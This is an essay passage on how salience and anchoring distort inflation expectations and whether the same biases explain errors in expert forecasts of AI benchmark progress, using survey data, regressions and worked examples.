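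Yarrow Bouchard, the reader who first noticed the mistake, also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard thought this was far too much progress for the slowest option, and worried that calling it "slow" would raise people's expectations. The institute replied that panelists who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the closest match, and that other people thought AI had already reached that level.

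Bouchard's objection now looks weak for software. In May 2026, METR measured a time horizon of just over three hours at an 80% success rate, and the horizon at 50% is longer. Robots support the objection better. Bouchard pointed out that the Metaculus crowd didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. If software advances quickly while robots lag, panelists in 2030 could agree on every fact and still vote for different scenarios.

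## What have inflation surveys shown about salience and anchoring?

Economists have studied errors in inflation forecasts for decades. The University of Michigan has asked American households about future prices since 1953, at first three times a year and monthly since 1978. Economists have answered similar questions in the Survey of Professional Forecasters since 1968. Governments publish inflation every month, so anyone can check a one-year forecast a year later and see whether it was too high or too low.

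Even the nearly 600 monthly Michigan surveys since 1978 provide far fewer than 600 independent tests, because one-year forecasts made a month apart share eleven of their twelve months. The surveys span fewer than fifty separate years, but those years include the high inflation around 1980, a long period of low inflation and the surge of 2021 and 2022, so forecasters had many chances to be wrong in both directions.

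### How much households overestimate inflation

For *Exposure to Grocery Prices and Inflation Expectations* (2021), D'Acunto, Malmendier and colleagues surveyed American households in June 2015 and June 2016, when inflation was around 1%. On average, the 59,126 people in their main sample expected inflation of 4.67% over the next year, about 3.7 points too high.

The median answer was only 2%, about one point too high. A quarter of people expected zero inflation or falling prices, while a quarter expected 6% or more, with some answers as high as 50%. These high answers pulled up the mean. Many people chose multiples of five, which suggests they were unsure and picked a round number.

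Most of this error came from people's mistaken beliefs about recent inflation. They believed that inflation over the previous year had been 4.44%, so on average they were forecasting almost no change, which was reasonable given that belief.

### The prices people see most often

One explanation for such beliefs is salience, meaning that people give too much weight to the prices they notice. To test this, D'Acunto and colleagues matched the survey answers to records of what each household had bought. The records came from a consumer panel run by the market research company Nielsen, whose members scan the barcodes of their shopping at home. The scanned purchases make up about a quarter of their total spending. The researchers compared the prices each household paid in the year before the survey with those it had paid a year earlier.

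They then combined the price changes in two ways. One weights each product by how much people spend on it, as official price indices do, and the other by how often the household buys it. Suppose a family buys 100 cartons of milk at $3 and one coffee machine at $300. If milk goes up by 10% and the coffee machine goes down by 10%, the family's inflation rate is zero when weighted by spending but 9.8% when weighted by frequency.

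| | Weighted by spending | Weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Average price change in households' shopping | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Gap in expected inflation between the lowest and highest eighths of households | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Extra expected inflation for each standard deviation of price change | 0.17 points | 0.20 points |

When the researchers put both measures into the same analysis, the spending measure lost nearly all of its predictive power, while that of the frequency measure barely fell. People seem to judge inflation by what they buy every week, even if it takes up little of their budget.

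Price rises also counted for more than price falls. A one-standard-deviation increase in price rises went with expected inflation 0.21 percentage points higher, while price falls had no detectable effect. The difference remained after the researchers removed temporary sales. This asymmetry pushes everyone's estimate upward. If half of a family's products go up by 4% and the other half go down by 2%, prices have risen by 1% on average, but someone who treats the falls as no change will estimate 2%.

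An earlier draft, *Exposure to Daily Price Changes and Inflation Expectations*, emphasized the size of price changes as well as their frequency. The published version emphasizes their frequency and direction. Volatile prices had no special influence, and neither did the prices of products that the household had stopped buying.

These effects are real but small. The frequency measure has a standard deviation of 5.85 points, so a household whose frequent purchases rose in price by one extra point expected only about 0.03 to 0.05 points more inflation. Grocery prices help predict which households expect more inflation than others, but on these figures their effect is much too small to explain an average error of 3.7 points.

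D'Acunto and colleagues think random noise in the answers hides a larger role for grocery prices. These prices explained less than 10% of the differences in inflation expectations between individuals, but as much as 66% when the researchers averaged the answers over large regions of the country. They acknowledge that averaging may also remove other differences between people.

### Experiments with supermarket prices

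Shopping records can't fully show that prices affect expectations, because people who expect high inflation may shop differently. An experiment can show this by randomizing the information people see. In *Inflation Expectations, Learning, and Supermarket Prices*, Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2017) surveyed people in the United States, where inflation was low, and Argentina, where it was above 20%. They showed randomly chosen respondents official inflation statistics, price changes for a few supermarket products, or both, then asked how much inflation they expected.

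Both the official inflation figure and the information about a handful of products changed people's answers. Even people who had just read the official figure, which summarises thousands of prices, gave substantial weight to the few products. Americans changed their minds more readily than Argentines, probably because people who live with low inflation have little reason to form a firm opinion about it.

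The researchers also interviewed shoppers leaving a supermarket in Argentina and compared the prices the shoppers remembered from earlier visits with the actual prices. The price changes people remembered were almost unrelated to the actual changes, yet people who remembered larger increases expected more inflation. These shoppers had already seen the true prices and misremembered them, so better information about shop prices would not have helped them much.

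### Inflation over a lifetime

Some memories go back decades. Malmendier and Nagel (2012), in *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, used 57 years of the Michigan survey to test whether people give more weight to inflation they have lived through than to inflation before they were born. They assumed that people form a view of how high inflation usually is and how long it lasts, and adjust that view each quarter when inflation surprises them. The size of the adjustment depends on age:

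weight on the latest surprise = 3.04 / age in quarters

The researchers estimated the value of 3.04 from the survey. A value of 1 would mean that every quarter since birth counts equally, and a higher value means that recent years count more. A 30-year-old has lived through 120 quarters and gives the latest surprise a weight of 2.5%, while a 60-year-old gives it 1.3%. If inflation comes in four points above expectations, the younger person's estimate of normal inflation rises by about 0.10 points and the older person's by 0.05. After several years of such surprises, their estimates are far apart.

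By around 1980, after the high inflation of the 1970s, people under 40 expected almost three percentage points more inflation than people over 60, who also remembered the low inflation of the 1950s and 1960s. The gap closed only after many years of moderate inflation. Over the whole period, when the model's forecasts for two age groups differed by one point because of the inflation they had lived through, the groups' stated expectations differed by 0.67 points on average.

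The researchers compared people of different ages in the same quarter, so news that reached everybody can't explain the result. Older people buy different things, but adjusting for the prices of what they buy, or for petrol prices, made little difference. According to the published version, Malmendier and Nagel (2016), the same experiences also help explain how much households borrow and which mortgages they choose.

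Experts are affected too. Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017), in *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, found that the inflation American central bankers had lived through helps predict their votes on interest rates. A vote depends on how much someone dislikes inflation as well as how much they expect, so this is weaker evidence about forecasts than the household survey. But the central bankers had the full historical data and a large research staff, so a lack of information probably doesn't explain the effect. In a later review of such effects, Malmendier argues that they persist even in fully informed people but fade as new experience builds up.

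Lifetime experience can bias inflation expectations in either direction. People who grew up with high inflation tend to expect too much of it once it has fallen, while people who grew up with low inflation are slow to expect it to rise.

### "Prices in general" and "inflation"

Households answer a question about "prices in general" in the Michigan survey and about inflation in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's survey. Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues compared these wordings in experiments published in 2012. Questions about "prices in general" led people to think more about their own shopping, and their answers more closely followed the prices they expected for food and transport. Their answers also varied more than those of people asked about "inflation".

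In two earlier studies, Bruine de Bruin, van der Klaauw and Topa (2011) looked at what people think about when they answer inflation surveys. In the first, they asked some participants to recall any price changes, some to recall the largest ones and others to estimate the average change. The first two groups both recalled extreme examples and then gave more extreme forecasts than the third. In the second study, the researchers gave no prompt, but half of the participants thought of particular prices anyway, and that half gave more extreme forecasts than the rest.

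Differences in wording don't explain every gap between surveys, however. In May 2025, after the United States announced large tariffs, the median one-year forecast was 6.6% in the Michigan survey and 3.2% in the New York survey. A year earlier, the wording differed in the same way, but the two medians were almost identical. Different samples and methods, and strong political divisions over the tariffs, probably explain more of the 2025 gap than wording does.

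The answer options also affect forecasts. Many surveys ask people to divide 100% among ranges such as 0–2% and 2–4%. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, gave different people different sets of ranges. Forecasts rose when the ranges moved up, and they were more spread out when the ranges were wider. Respondents seem to take the ranges as a hint about the true answer.

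People's inflation expectations also respond strongly to numbers they are given as information. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber tested eight kinds of message about inflation on members of the same Nielsen panel. Telling people the Federal Reserve's 2% target changed their expectations about as much as giving them the central bank's full statement to read. This may be sensible learning, because the target is relevant and many people don't know it. To show that people overreact to a number, researchers need to know how much it should change their expectations.

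### Professional forecasts that stay near the last figure

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that an irrelevant number can shift people's estimates. They had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

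Professional forecasters have a more reasonable anchor, last month's figure. *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices* (Campbell and Sharpe, 2007) examined average expert forecasts of monthly US economic data from 1990 to 2006. Last month's figure is useful evidence about this month's, so staying near it is a bias only if the forecasts would have been more accurate had they moved further away.

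Suppose the best possible forecast of this month's growth in retail sales is 0.6%, and last month's growth was 0.2%. A forecaster who puts a quarter of the weight on last month's figure will say 0.5%. The forecast has moved 0.3 points from the old figure and is still 0.1 points short, so the expected error is a third of the distance moved. In general, if forecasters put a share w of the weight on the old figure:

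expected error = w / (1 − w) × (forecast − last month's figure)

An efficient forecast would give the anchor no weight (w = 0), and nobody could predict its error from how far it had moved from the anchor. Campbell and Sharpe found significant anchoring in forecasts of a broad range of the monthly figures.

Investors seem to have learned to correct for the bias in the average forecast. According to the 2009 version by Campbell and Sharpe, when the published data differed from the experts' forecast, bond yields responded only to the part of the surprise that could not have been predicted from the experts' anchoring.

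Still, the average forecast can stay too close to the old figure even if no individual forecaster is anchored to it. Each forecaster may have different private information and sensibly treat it with caution. The average then moves too little, because the information would be very reliable if they pooled it. Telling this apart from individual anchoring requires individual forecasts.

### A test of whether forecasts move enough

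Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, devised a more general test, which compares each forecast with the previous forecast of the same quantity. It fits this line to many past forecasts:

forecast error = a + b × forecast revision

If forecasters use everything they know, b should be zero, because the revision is part of what they know. A positive b means that the average forecast tends to move too little. When it goes up, the outcome tends to be even higher, and when it goes down, even lower. A negative b means that the average forecast tends to move too far.

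The constant, a, is the average error when forecasters have not revised their forecasts. A group with a positive b and an a of zero revises its forecasts too slowly in both directions but is not biased in either. Its errors will be mostly positive while inflation is rising and mostly negative while it is falling.

One way to get a positive b is for some people not to pay attention. In the sticky-information model, a share s of forecasters keep their old forecast each quarter, and the rest switch to the best forecast that the evidence allows. The average forecast is then:

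new average = (1 − s) × best forecast + s × old average

Rearranging this gives the distance that the average still has to go:

best forecast − new average = s / (1 − s) × (new average − old average)

The outcome differs from the best forecast only by unforeseeable surprises, which are unrelated to the revision. The expected error is therefore s / (1 − s) times the revision, so b = s / (1 − s).

For professional forecasts of US inflation, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated b at about 1.2. That makes s, the share of forecasters who don't update in a given quarter, 1.2 / 2.2, or about 0.55. If everyone expects 2% inflation and news arrives that justifies 4%, the average forecast rises only to 2.9% that quarter, because 55% of forecasters don't update. It has moved 0.9 points and has 1.1 points to go, about 1.2 times as much. With 45% updating each quarter, forecasters update about every 2.2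 quarters on average, or every six to seven months.

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.5, so the data fit values of b from roughly 0.2 to 2.2 and values of s from about 0.2 to 0.7. The constant was close to zero. Professional forecasters were slow to revise their forecasts, but over the whole period they didn't consistently expect too much or too little inflation.

The test result doesn't imply that more than half of professional economists ignore a quarter's news, which would seem odd. In the noisy-information model, everyone updates every quarter, but each forecaster sees an imperfect signal and gives it a weight G of less than 1. Then b = (1 − G) / G, so a b of 1.2 means that forecasters give new information a weight of about 0.45. The slope of the average forecast is the same in both models, so we can't use it to determine which is right.

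### Individuals who overreact and averages that lag

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the same test on both individual professionals' forecasts and the averages. In both the sticky and the noisy model, b would be zero for individuals who used their own information well, but it was typically negative. Forecasters who raised their own forecasts tended to raise them too far, even though the average forecast moved too little.

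Both can be true. Suppose each forecaster receives a private signal of how much inflation will change, and half of the variation in these signals is noise. A forecaster who sees a signal of +4 points should raise their forecast by 2 points. One who overreacts, using 60% of the signal instead of 50%, raises it by 2.4 points, which makes the forecast 0.4 points too high on average. Dividing the error (−0.4) by the revision (2.4) gives an individual slope of −0.17.

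Now suppose that inflation does rise by two points. Some signals are too high and others too low, but across many forecasters the noise cancels and the average signal is +2. Everyone uses 60% of their signal, so the average forecast rises by 1.2 points, which leaves it 0.8 points too low. The slope for the average is 0.8 / 1.2, or +0.67. If the forecasters had used their signals correctly, the slope would have been +1, so their overreaction made the average more accurate.

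Bordalo and colleagues explain the overreaction with their theory of diagnostic expectations. After good news, people think too much about the outcomes it has made more likely, and so overestimate the chance of those outcomes. This is close to salience, since the news draws attention to some possibilities at the expense of others. Individual overreaction also means that sluggish average forecasts are poor evidence that individuals are anchored. Advising people in the example to react more strongly to news would improve the average forecast but make each person's own forecast worse.

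### The surge of 2021 and 2022

The rise in US inflation from about 1% in late 2020 to a peak of 9.1% in June 2022 severely tested all of these ideas. Federal Reserve officials publish projections every quarter. Inflation over 2021, on their preferred measure, was first reported as 5.5%.

| Projection made in | Median forecast | Revision | Error | Error predicted by a slope of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
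| December 2020 | 1.8% | | +3.7 | |
| March 2021 | 2.4% | +0.6 | +3.1 | +0.7 |
| June 2021 | 3.4% | +1.0 | +2.1 | +1.2 |
| September 2021 | 4.2% | +0.8 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| December 2021 | 5.3% | +1.1 | +0.2 | +1.3 |

The officials raised their forecast four times in a row, as forecasters who update too slowly would. In June 2021, applying the slope from the older data would have raised the forecast from 3.4% to 4.6% and removed more than half of the error. By December, when most of the year's data were in, the same correction would have made the forecast more than a percentage point too high.

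The correction also fails when inflation changes direction. In December 2022, officials raised their projection for 2023 from 2.8% to 3.1%. Applying the slope would have raised it further, to about 3.5%, but inflation came in below 3%. A run of upward revisions also doesn't by itself prove that officials were slow to adjust, because new shocks kept arriving in 2021 and each revision may have been a fair response to the latest one. All five projections are for the same year, so their errors are closer to one surprise than to five separate ones.

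In the Michigan survey each June, households' median forecast for inflation over the next year was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, compared with consumer price inflation over the following twelve months.

| Forecast made in June | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.7% | 0.6% | −2.1 |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 5.4% | +2.4 |
| 2021 | 4.2% | 9.1% | +4.9 |
| 2022 | 5.3% | 3.0% | −2.3 |
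| 2023 | 3.3% | 3.0% | −0.3 |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 2.7% | −0.3 |

Four of the six errors are negative, consistent with households' usual tendency to expect too much inflation. But the average error is +0.4 points because the 2021 error was so large. Households also did more than repeat the current rate. In June 2022, when inflation was 9.1%, the median respondent correctly expected it to fall, but the expected fall, to 5.3%, was too small. Over the six years, the no-change rule would have missed by 2.7 points on average, compared with about 2 for households.

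People also paid more attention to inflation as it rose. *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know* (Weber et al., 2025) compared experiments in several countries in which researchers gave households or firms facts about inflation. The facts changed people's expectations less when inflation was high, because they had already heard the news. The share of people who fail to update therefore varies, so a correction for it based on years when few people follow inflation will be too large for a period when most people do.

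### The other meaning of "anchored"

Central bankers call expectations "anchored" when people's long-run forecasts stay near the inflation target whatever inflation is doing this year, and they consider this good. In psychology, anchoring is the error of keeping a forecast too close to a starting number. Someone who throughout 2022 expected 2% inflation ten years ahead had anchored expectations in the central bankers' sense. Whether that person also made the psychologists' error depends on whether inflation returns to target and stays there.

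Researchers need outcomes to test for the psychological error, because they have to show that forecasts would have been more accurate if they had moved further. They can test whether expectations are anchored to a target without outcomes, by checking whether long-run forecasts respond to short-run news. In the spring of 2022, the median Michigan respondent expected inflation of more than 5% over the next year but only about 3% a year over the next five to ten. Most economists took this as a sign that long-run expectations had stayed anchored.

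An inflation target doesn't anchor expectations if people haven't heard of it or don't believe it. New Zealand was the first country to adopt one, and nearly 25 years later Olivier Coibion and colleagues surveyed managers of its firms. According to the passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, the managers disagreed widely about both past and future inflation, and their average estimate of recent inflation was much higher than that of professional forecasters. Part of the reason is that following inflation takes effort, and many firms had little to gain from doing so while inflation stayed low.

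## Do salience and anchoring explain the errors in AI forecasts?

The habits that distort inflation forecasts could also distort forecasts about AI. People who anchor on the current score will expect too little change, and because benchmark records can only rise, their forecasts will be too low. People who update slowly will revise their forecasts in the right direction after news, but not far enough, so outcomes will tend to be higher than forecasts that were just revised upward. Salience could push forecasts too high or too low, depending on which events people notice.

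Economists have tested inflation surveys for salience and anchoring many times, but nobody seems to have published the same tests on a survey of AI forecasts. The published medians are enough for rough versions of these tests. Any conclusions would be inferences, which can be partly checked against the respondents' written explanations.

### Equal steps in points or in odds

Forecasters can stay too close to the current score by simply adding last year's gain to it. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 10% to 20% in a year. A forecaster who expects the same percentage-point gain each year will predict 30%, 40% and 50% for the next three years.

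Another forecaster thinks in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 20% means 1 to 4, so the odds grew by a factor of 2.25. If they keep growing by that factor each year, their logarithm, called the log-odds, rises by about 0.81 a year.

| Years from now | Equal steps in points | Equal steps in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 36% |
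| 2 | 40% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 74% |

The log-odds pattern is plausible for a benchmark with many problems of medium difficulty and few that are very easy or very hard. A steadily improving system's score would then rise slowly at first, quickly around 50%, and slowly near the top, making an S-shaped curve.

Some LEAP panelists reasoned this way about FrontierMath, according to the written explanations that Murphy and colleagues published. One with a high forecast had noticed "jumps of around 5 points" every couple of months and expected bigger jumps as scores approached 50%. Panelists with low forecasts often mentioned the S-curve too, but thought AI was already reaching the flat part. The record score they had read was 19%. An S-curve that flattens near 19% levels off far below 100%, so these panelists either expected AI never to solve most of the problems or misjudged where AI was on the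 curve.

The rise in the FrontierMath record from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025 shows which kind of step would have worked better.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Score |
|---|---|
| Equal steps in points | 34% |
| Equal steps in log-odds | 77% |
| Median LEAP expert | 31% |
| Outcome | 40.7% |

Assuming equal steps in percentage points gave a much closer forecast. Log-odds are unreliable at very low scores, where one or two extra correct answers change them a lot, but starting from 2% instead of 1% would still have given a forecast of 65%. The experts' forecast was about 10 points too low, and a log-odds forecast would have been too high by a larger amount.

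These medians also make the panel's forecasts look better than Todd's account does. He says he forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most. But LEAP asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so his 32% was probably for 2025. The median expert expected 31% in 2025 and 55% in 2027, which implies about 43% at the end of 2026. The panel therefore didn't expect the 2026 score to be below the level AI reached in 2025. The typical expert also gave a 50% chance that the 2025 score would be between 23.3% and 41.3%, and it fell just inside that range.

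### Expecting a slowdown

The experts' forecasts for later years have a different problem. The pace they imply falls with each period, whether we measure it in points or in log-odds.

| Benchmark and period | Experts' median path | Points per year | Log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, April to December 2025 | 19% to 31% | 17 | 0.92 |
| FrontierMath, 2026–27 | 31% to 55% | 12 | 0.50 |
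| FrontierMath, 2028–30 | 55% to 75% | 7 | 0.30 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | 7% to 14% | 7 | 0.8 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2027–30 | 14% to 33% | 5 | 0.3 |

The panel's time-horizon forecasts slow down in the same way after 2026. Someone who added the same number of percentage points each month would have been more accurate. At the earlier pace of about 1.8 points a month, the FrontierMath record would have reached roughly 77% by the end of 2027, 22 points above the experts' median forecast.

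Anchoring on the current score therefore doesn't describe these forecasts well. The panelists moved far from 19%, but they doubted that the recent pace would last. Some wrote that high-quality mathematical data would run short, and others that AI companies might lose interest in the benchmark after 2028. Such doubts are sometimes right. In 2022, Jacob Steinhardt assumed that gains on MATH would slow to 60% of their earlier pace, and his forecast was within four points of the result. A median forecast can also show slowing because forecasters give some weight to a complete stall.

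### How far forecasts moved from the starting value

Another check for anchoring is to divide the change forecasters expected by the change that occurred. If forecasters always gave their starting value the same weight, this ratio would be about the same for every question.

| Quantity | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome | Expected change as a share of actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 (LEAP) | 7% | 14% | At least 33% | 27% or less |
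| AI company revenue, 2025 (AI Digest) | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Work hours using AI, 2025 (LEAP) | 2% | 4% | 5.7% | 54% |
| FrontierMath, 2025 (LEAP) | 19% | 31% | 40.7% | 55% |
| Cybench, 2025 (AI Digest) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld, 2025 (AI Digest) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| RE-Bench, 2025 (AI Digest) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 (AI Digest) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
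| Public concern, 2025 (AI Digest) | 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | About 700% |

Most of the shares are below 100%, which for quantities that rose just means that the forecasts were too low. The wide spread is more informative, because a constant tendency to stay near the starting value can't produce both 27% and 700%. A weaker or more variable tendency could still have affected the forecasts.

A forecaster can also start from the printed value and end up far from it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who helped write the LEAP paper, explains how he forecast the share of ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles. He checked the logic behind the printed figure of 0.27%, looked at how other technologies had spread, and assumed the share would double every year from that base. He therefore forecast 2.2%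 in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, a 64-fold increase over the printed figure.

People can also anchor on a number that is too high. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that many panelists relied on institutions' projections to forecast what share of US electricity AI would use. One cited a Boston Consulting Group projection of 7.5% in 2030 for all data centres. The median expert forecast 7% for AI alone, which is only part of what data centres do. If the experts anchored on projections like this one, their forecasts may be too high.

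Only an experiment could settle how much the starting value affects forecasts. The organisers would have to randomly assign respondents to see different true figures, such as the current record or the record from six months earlier, and compare their forecasts.

### Have forecasters updated too slowly?

LEAP panelists who rated AI's impact in 2040 twice, nine months apart, raised their average ratings only slightly, by 0.20 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of these 264 participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point. If large moves up and down were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as this one, roughly 40 people to 29, would happen by chance more than a fifth of the time.

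The change is clearer in the level people thought AI was most likely to reach. The share of experts who chose the level of electricity, a "technology of the century", rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters had most often chosen the level of credit cards, but in 2026 they, like the experts, most often chose electricity.

A small revision could mean that people updated too slowly, or that nine months of news didn't justify a bigger one. Economists test inflation forecasts by comparing errors with revisions. The same test could distinguish these explanations, but it needs a known outcome, and this question won't have one until 2040.

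Even then, 264 people answering one question won't be enough, because they will all share a single outcome. A higher outcome raises everyone's error by the same amount, which changes the constant in the test but not the slope. The slope across people would therefore be the same whether AI proved as important as credit cards or as agriculture. If opinions were equally spread out in both surveys, the slope would be −0.5, because people who raised their forecasts most tend to end up above the rest. That would look like overreaction, but it wouldn't show whether the panel had moved far enough.

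The test needs many questions with different outcomes, each forecast at least twice for the same date. Two rough examples exist. In 2021 the Hypermind forecasters expected a MATH score of 21% in June 2023. After Minerva they raised their forecast by 43 points to 64.1%, and the result was 69.6%. The remaining error of 5.5 points was only 13% of the revision. A slope of 1.2, the estimate for professional inflation forecasts, would have implied a score of 116%.

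The other example is AI Digest's FrontierMath question. The median forecast was about 40 points higher among people who answered after o3 was announced than among those who answered before, and the later median was about 10 points too high. So forecasters moved nearly far enough in one case and too far in the other. Both shifts followed a single spectacular result, though, and people may react more slowly to gradual progress. The AI Digest figures also compare different people before and after the news.

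LEAP could soon provide better examples. In spring 2026 its panelists forecast the 80% time horizon for the end of the year, so a second forecast before the deadline would provide a pair of forecasts within months. Its questions about work hours and self-driving trips in 2027 leave more time for repeats. The 2027 question about FrontierMath is less suitable because Epoch AI has since corrected many of the benchmark's math problems. Metaculus lets people revise their forecasts, and its question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* had a fixed date. The latest estimate, from 22 forecasters, was 42.4%, which was 1.7 percentage points too high. The test would be possible with dozens of such questions and their earlier forecasts.

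An experiment in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) shows an efficient way to collect forecast revisions and errors. Participants see 40 past values of a series and forecast the next two. In the following round, they see the first of those two values and forecast the second again, so every round produces a revision and, soon afterwards, an error. When a language model did the forecasting, the slope of errors on revisions was negative at all six levels of persistence tested, which means the model overreacted to recent information.

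Sarma and colleagues say it remains an open question whether researchers moved their date for human-level AI from 2061 to 2047 because of real progress or because they were following the old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away. The dates don't fit that habit well. They were 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Only the last falls within the 15 to 25 year range, so the habit may describe the latest forecast but not the revisions that led to it.

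### The announcement of o3

When the AI Digest survey opened, Binksmith and colleagues recall, people were widely discussing whether AI progress was "hitting a wall". Then OpenAI announced o3, and later respondents generally gave higher forecasts. One interpretation is that respondents gave too much weight to whatever people were discussing at the time, first the supposed wall and then o3.

But o3's score was also strong evidence, so respondents should have raised their FrontierMath forecasts. Only the final overshoot of about 10 points can count as an overreaction, and salience may not explain all of it. Respondents read that the record was 24%, and the later median forecast was about 27 points higher. If they had read 18.7%, the highest score Epoch AI ever measured for o3, and expected the same gain, they would have forecast about 45%, which would have halved the overshoot.

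RE-Bench allows a cleaner comparison because its printed record hardly changed when o3 came out. Forecasts for it rose anyway, so the news of o3 must have influenced people, unless the later respondents were more optimistic to begin with. Raising a forecast in response was reasonable if a model that is better at mathematics is likely to be better at machine learning problems too. The overall RE-Bench median was almost exactly right, so there is no sign that the news misled people.

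Epoch AI's analyst blames his high FrontierMath forecast partly on overreacting to o3. He also based it on the problems' difficulty levels. About a quarter are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, so he thought a model that could do most of the graduate problems might score near 75%. The levels turned out to be a poor guide to which problems AI could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

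### Vivid events can push either way

In January 2025, Demis Hassabis said the solution to a Millennium problem was a year or a year and a half away. LEAP panelists with high forecasts often cited this statement. Those with low forecasts usually ignored it or dismissed what companies say, and many pointed to how few of the problems mathematicians had solved in 25 years. Mayland says the statement was the biggest influence on his forecast. He gave a 40% chance of a solution by 2030, about twice the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

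Hassabis's remark was better evidence than the base rate in this case. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem 20 months after he made it, so he had the timing roughly right, even though his own company didn't get there first. Letting a famous person's memorable remark outweigh a long record looks like a textbook case of salience, but salience is an error only when people give an event more weight than it deserves. We can't tell whether they did from the fact that they mention it.

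Some of the forecasts were low because of how LEAP resolves the question, not because of mathematics or vivid news. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. Mayland found this rule and gave a 2% chance for 2027. He will almost certainly be right on that question, although AI solved the problem in 2026.

Other vivid memories lower forecasts. Panelists who expected few self-driving trips often recalled earlier broken promises, and one called the technology "absolutely notorious historically for overpromising". Seeing a driverless taxi on the street could raise forecasts. Grocery shopping mostly pushes households' inflation expectations up, because people notice price rises more than price falls. People who follow AI, by contrast, see impressive demonstrations, embarrassing failures and exaggerated promises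 in no fixed proportion, so salience can explain particular errors in either direction better than it can explain a general tendency to forecast too low.

### Other explanations for low forecasts

AI progress sped up after 2024, and sensible people could have failed to expect it. Suppose a forecaster thinks the old and new trends are equally likely to continue. The old trend leads to a score of 30% on each of ten benchmarks and the new one to 50%, so the forecaster predicts 40% on each. If the faster trend continues, all ten forecasts are 10 points too low, but the errors all come from one reasonable judgment about the trend. Todd says many of his forecasts from early 2025 were halfway between the two trends.

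This explanation fits the errors of 2025 well but not the earlier ones, because the MATH and MMLU surprises came in 2022 and 2023, before this acceleration. It also becomes less convincing as the faster trend continues. When LEAP panelists forecast LiveCodeBench Pro in late 2025, they had nearly two years of evidence for the faster trend. The slowdown they predicted for 2027 to 2030 is therefore a judgment about the future, not a failure to foresee an acceleration that had already happened.

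The choice of benchmarks could also make forecasts look too low. Researchers have little reason to build a benchmark that AI has already mastered or one on which it will make no progress for decades. One LEAP panelist remarked that many older benchmarks were "designed to be just within reach for current AI". If so, scores on these benchmarks will tend to rise soon after publication, and a forecaster who expects the average pace of AI progress will underestimate them.

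A benchmark's published record can fail to show how close the benchmark is to that rise. In October 2025, the best single run on FrontierMath scored 29%, but AI models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster who saw only the 29% would have missed how many more problems models could already solve some of the time. The record rose by almost 12 points before the end of the year.

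Selection of this kind should affect benchmarks more than other questions. Forecasts for the tasks that ESPAI has asked about since 2016 have erred in both directions, one way for laundry and the other for the Putnam contest. That is consistent with selection, but the tasks also include physical ones, where progress has been slower for other reasons. A stronger test would draw benchmarks at random from all those published by a certain date, including ones that nobody uses any more, and check whether forecasts for them were also too low.

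Careless answers might also explain the errors. On RE-Bench, respondents who forecast less than 0.9 tended to give little reasoning, and one called their forecast a naive guess. But some careless forecasts were too high. Epoch AI found forecasts above 1.82, the average of the problems' maximum scores, apparently from people who hadn't considered the limit. In LEAP, 47% of superforecasters' explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of experts', yet superforecasters usually expected less progress, so more effort evidently doesn't lead to higher forecasts.

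Reluctance to give extreme answers doesn't fit the evidence well either. It would pull high forecasts down but low ones up, yet superforecasters in the XPT gave AI only a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. A less extreme forecast would have been more accurate.

Language models also predict that scientific advances will come later than they do. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), the median error ranged from four months for LLaMA 3.3 to more than two years for GPT-4o. The models lack everyday experiences such as shopping, but they learned from human writing and may have picked up its caution. The comparison also included only advances with known dates, and the models could be too optimistic about advances that haven't happened yet.

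### Where the comparison with inflation fails

People who forecast inflation can check their predictions against a new figure every month. An AI researcher who predicted in 2016 when machines would fold laundry may never find out how accurate the forecast was, and by the time a benchmark question resolves, forecasters have often moved on to a harder benchmark. This lack of feedback could let any of these habits persist, but it also makes it hard to tell which of them is responsible for the errors.

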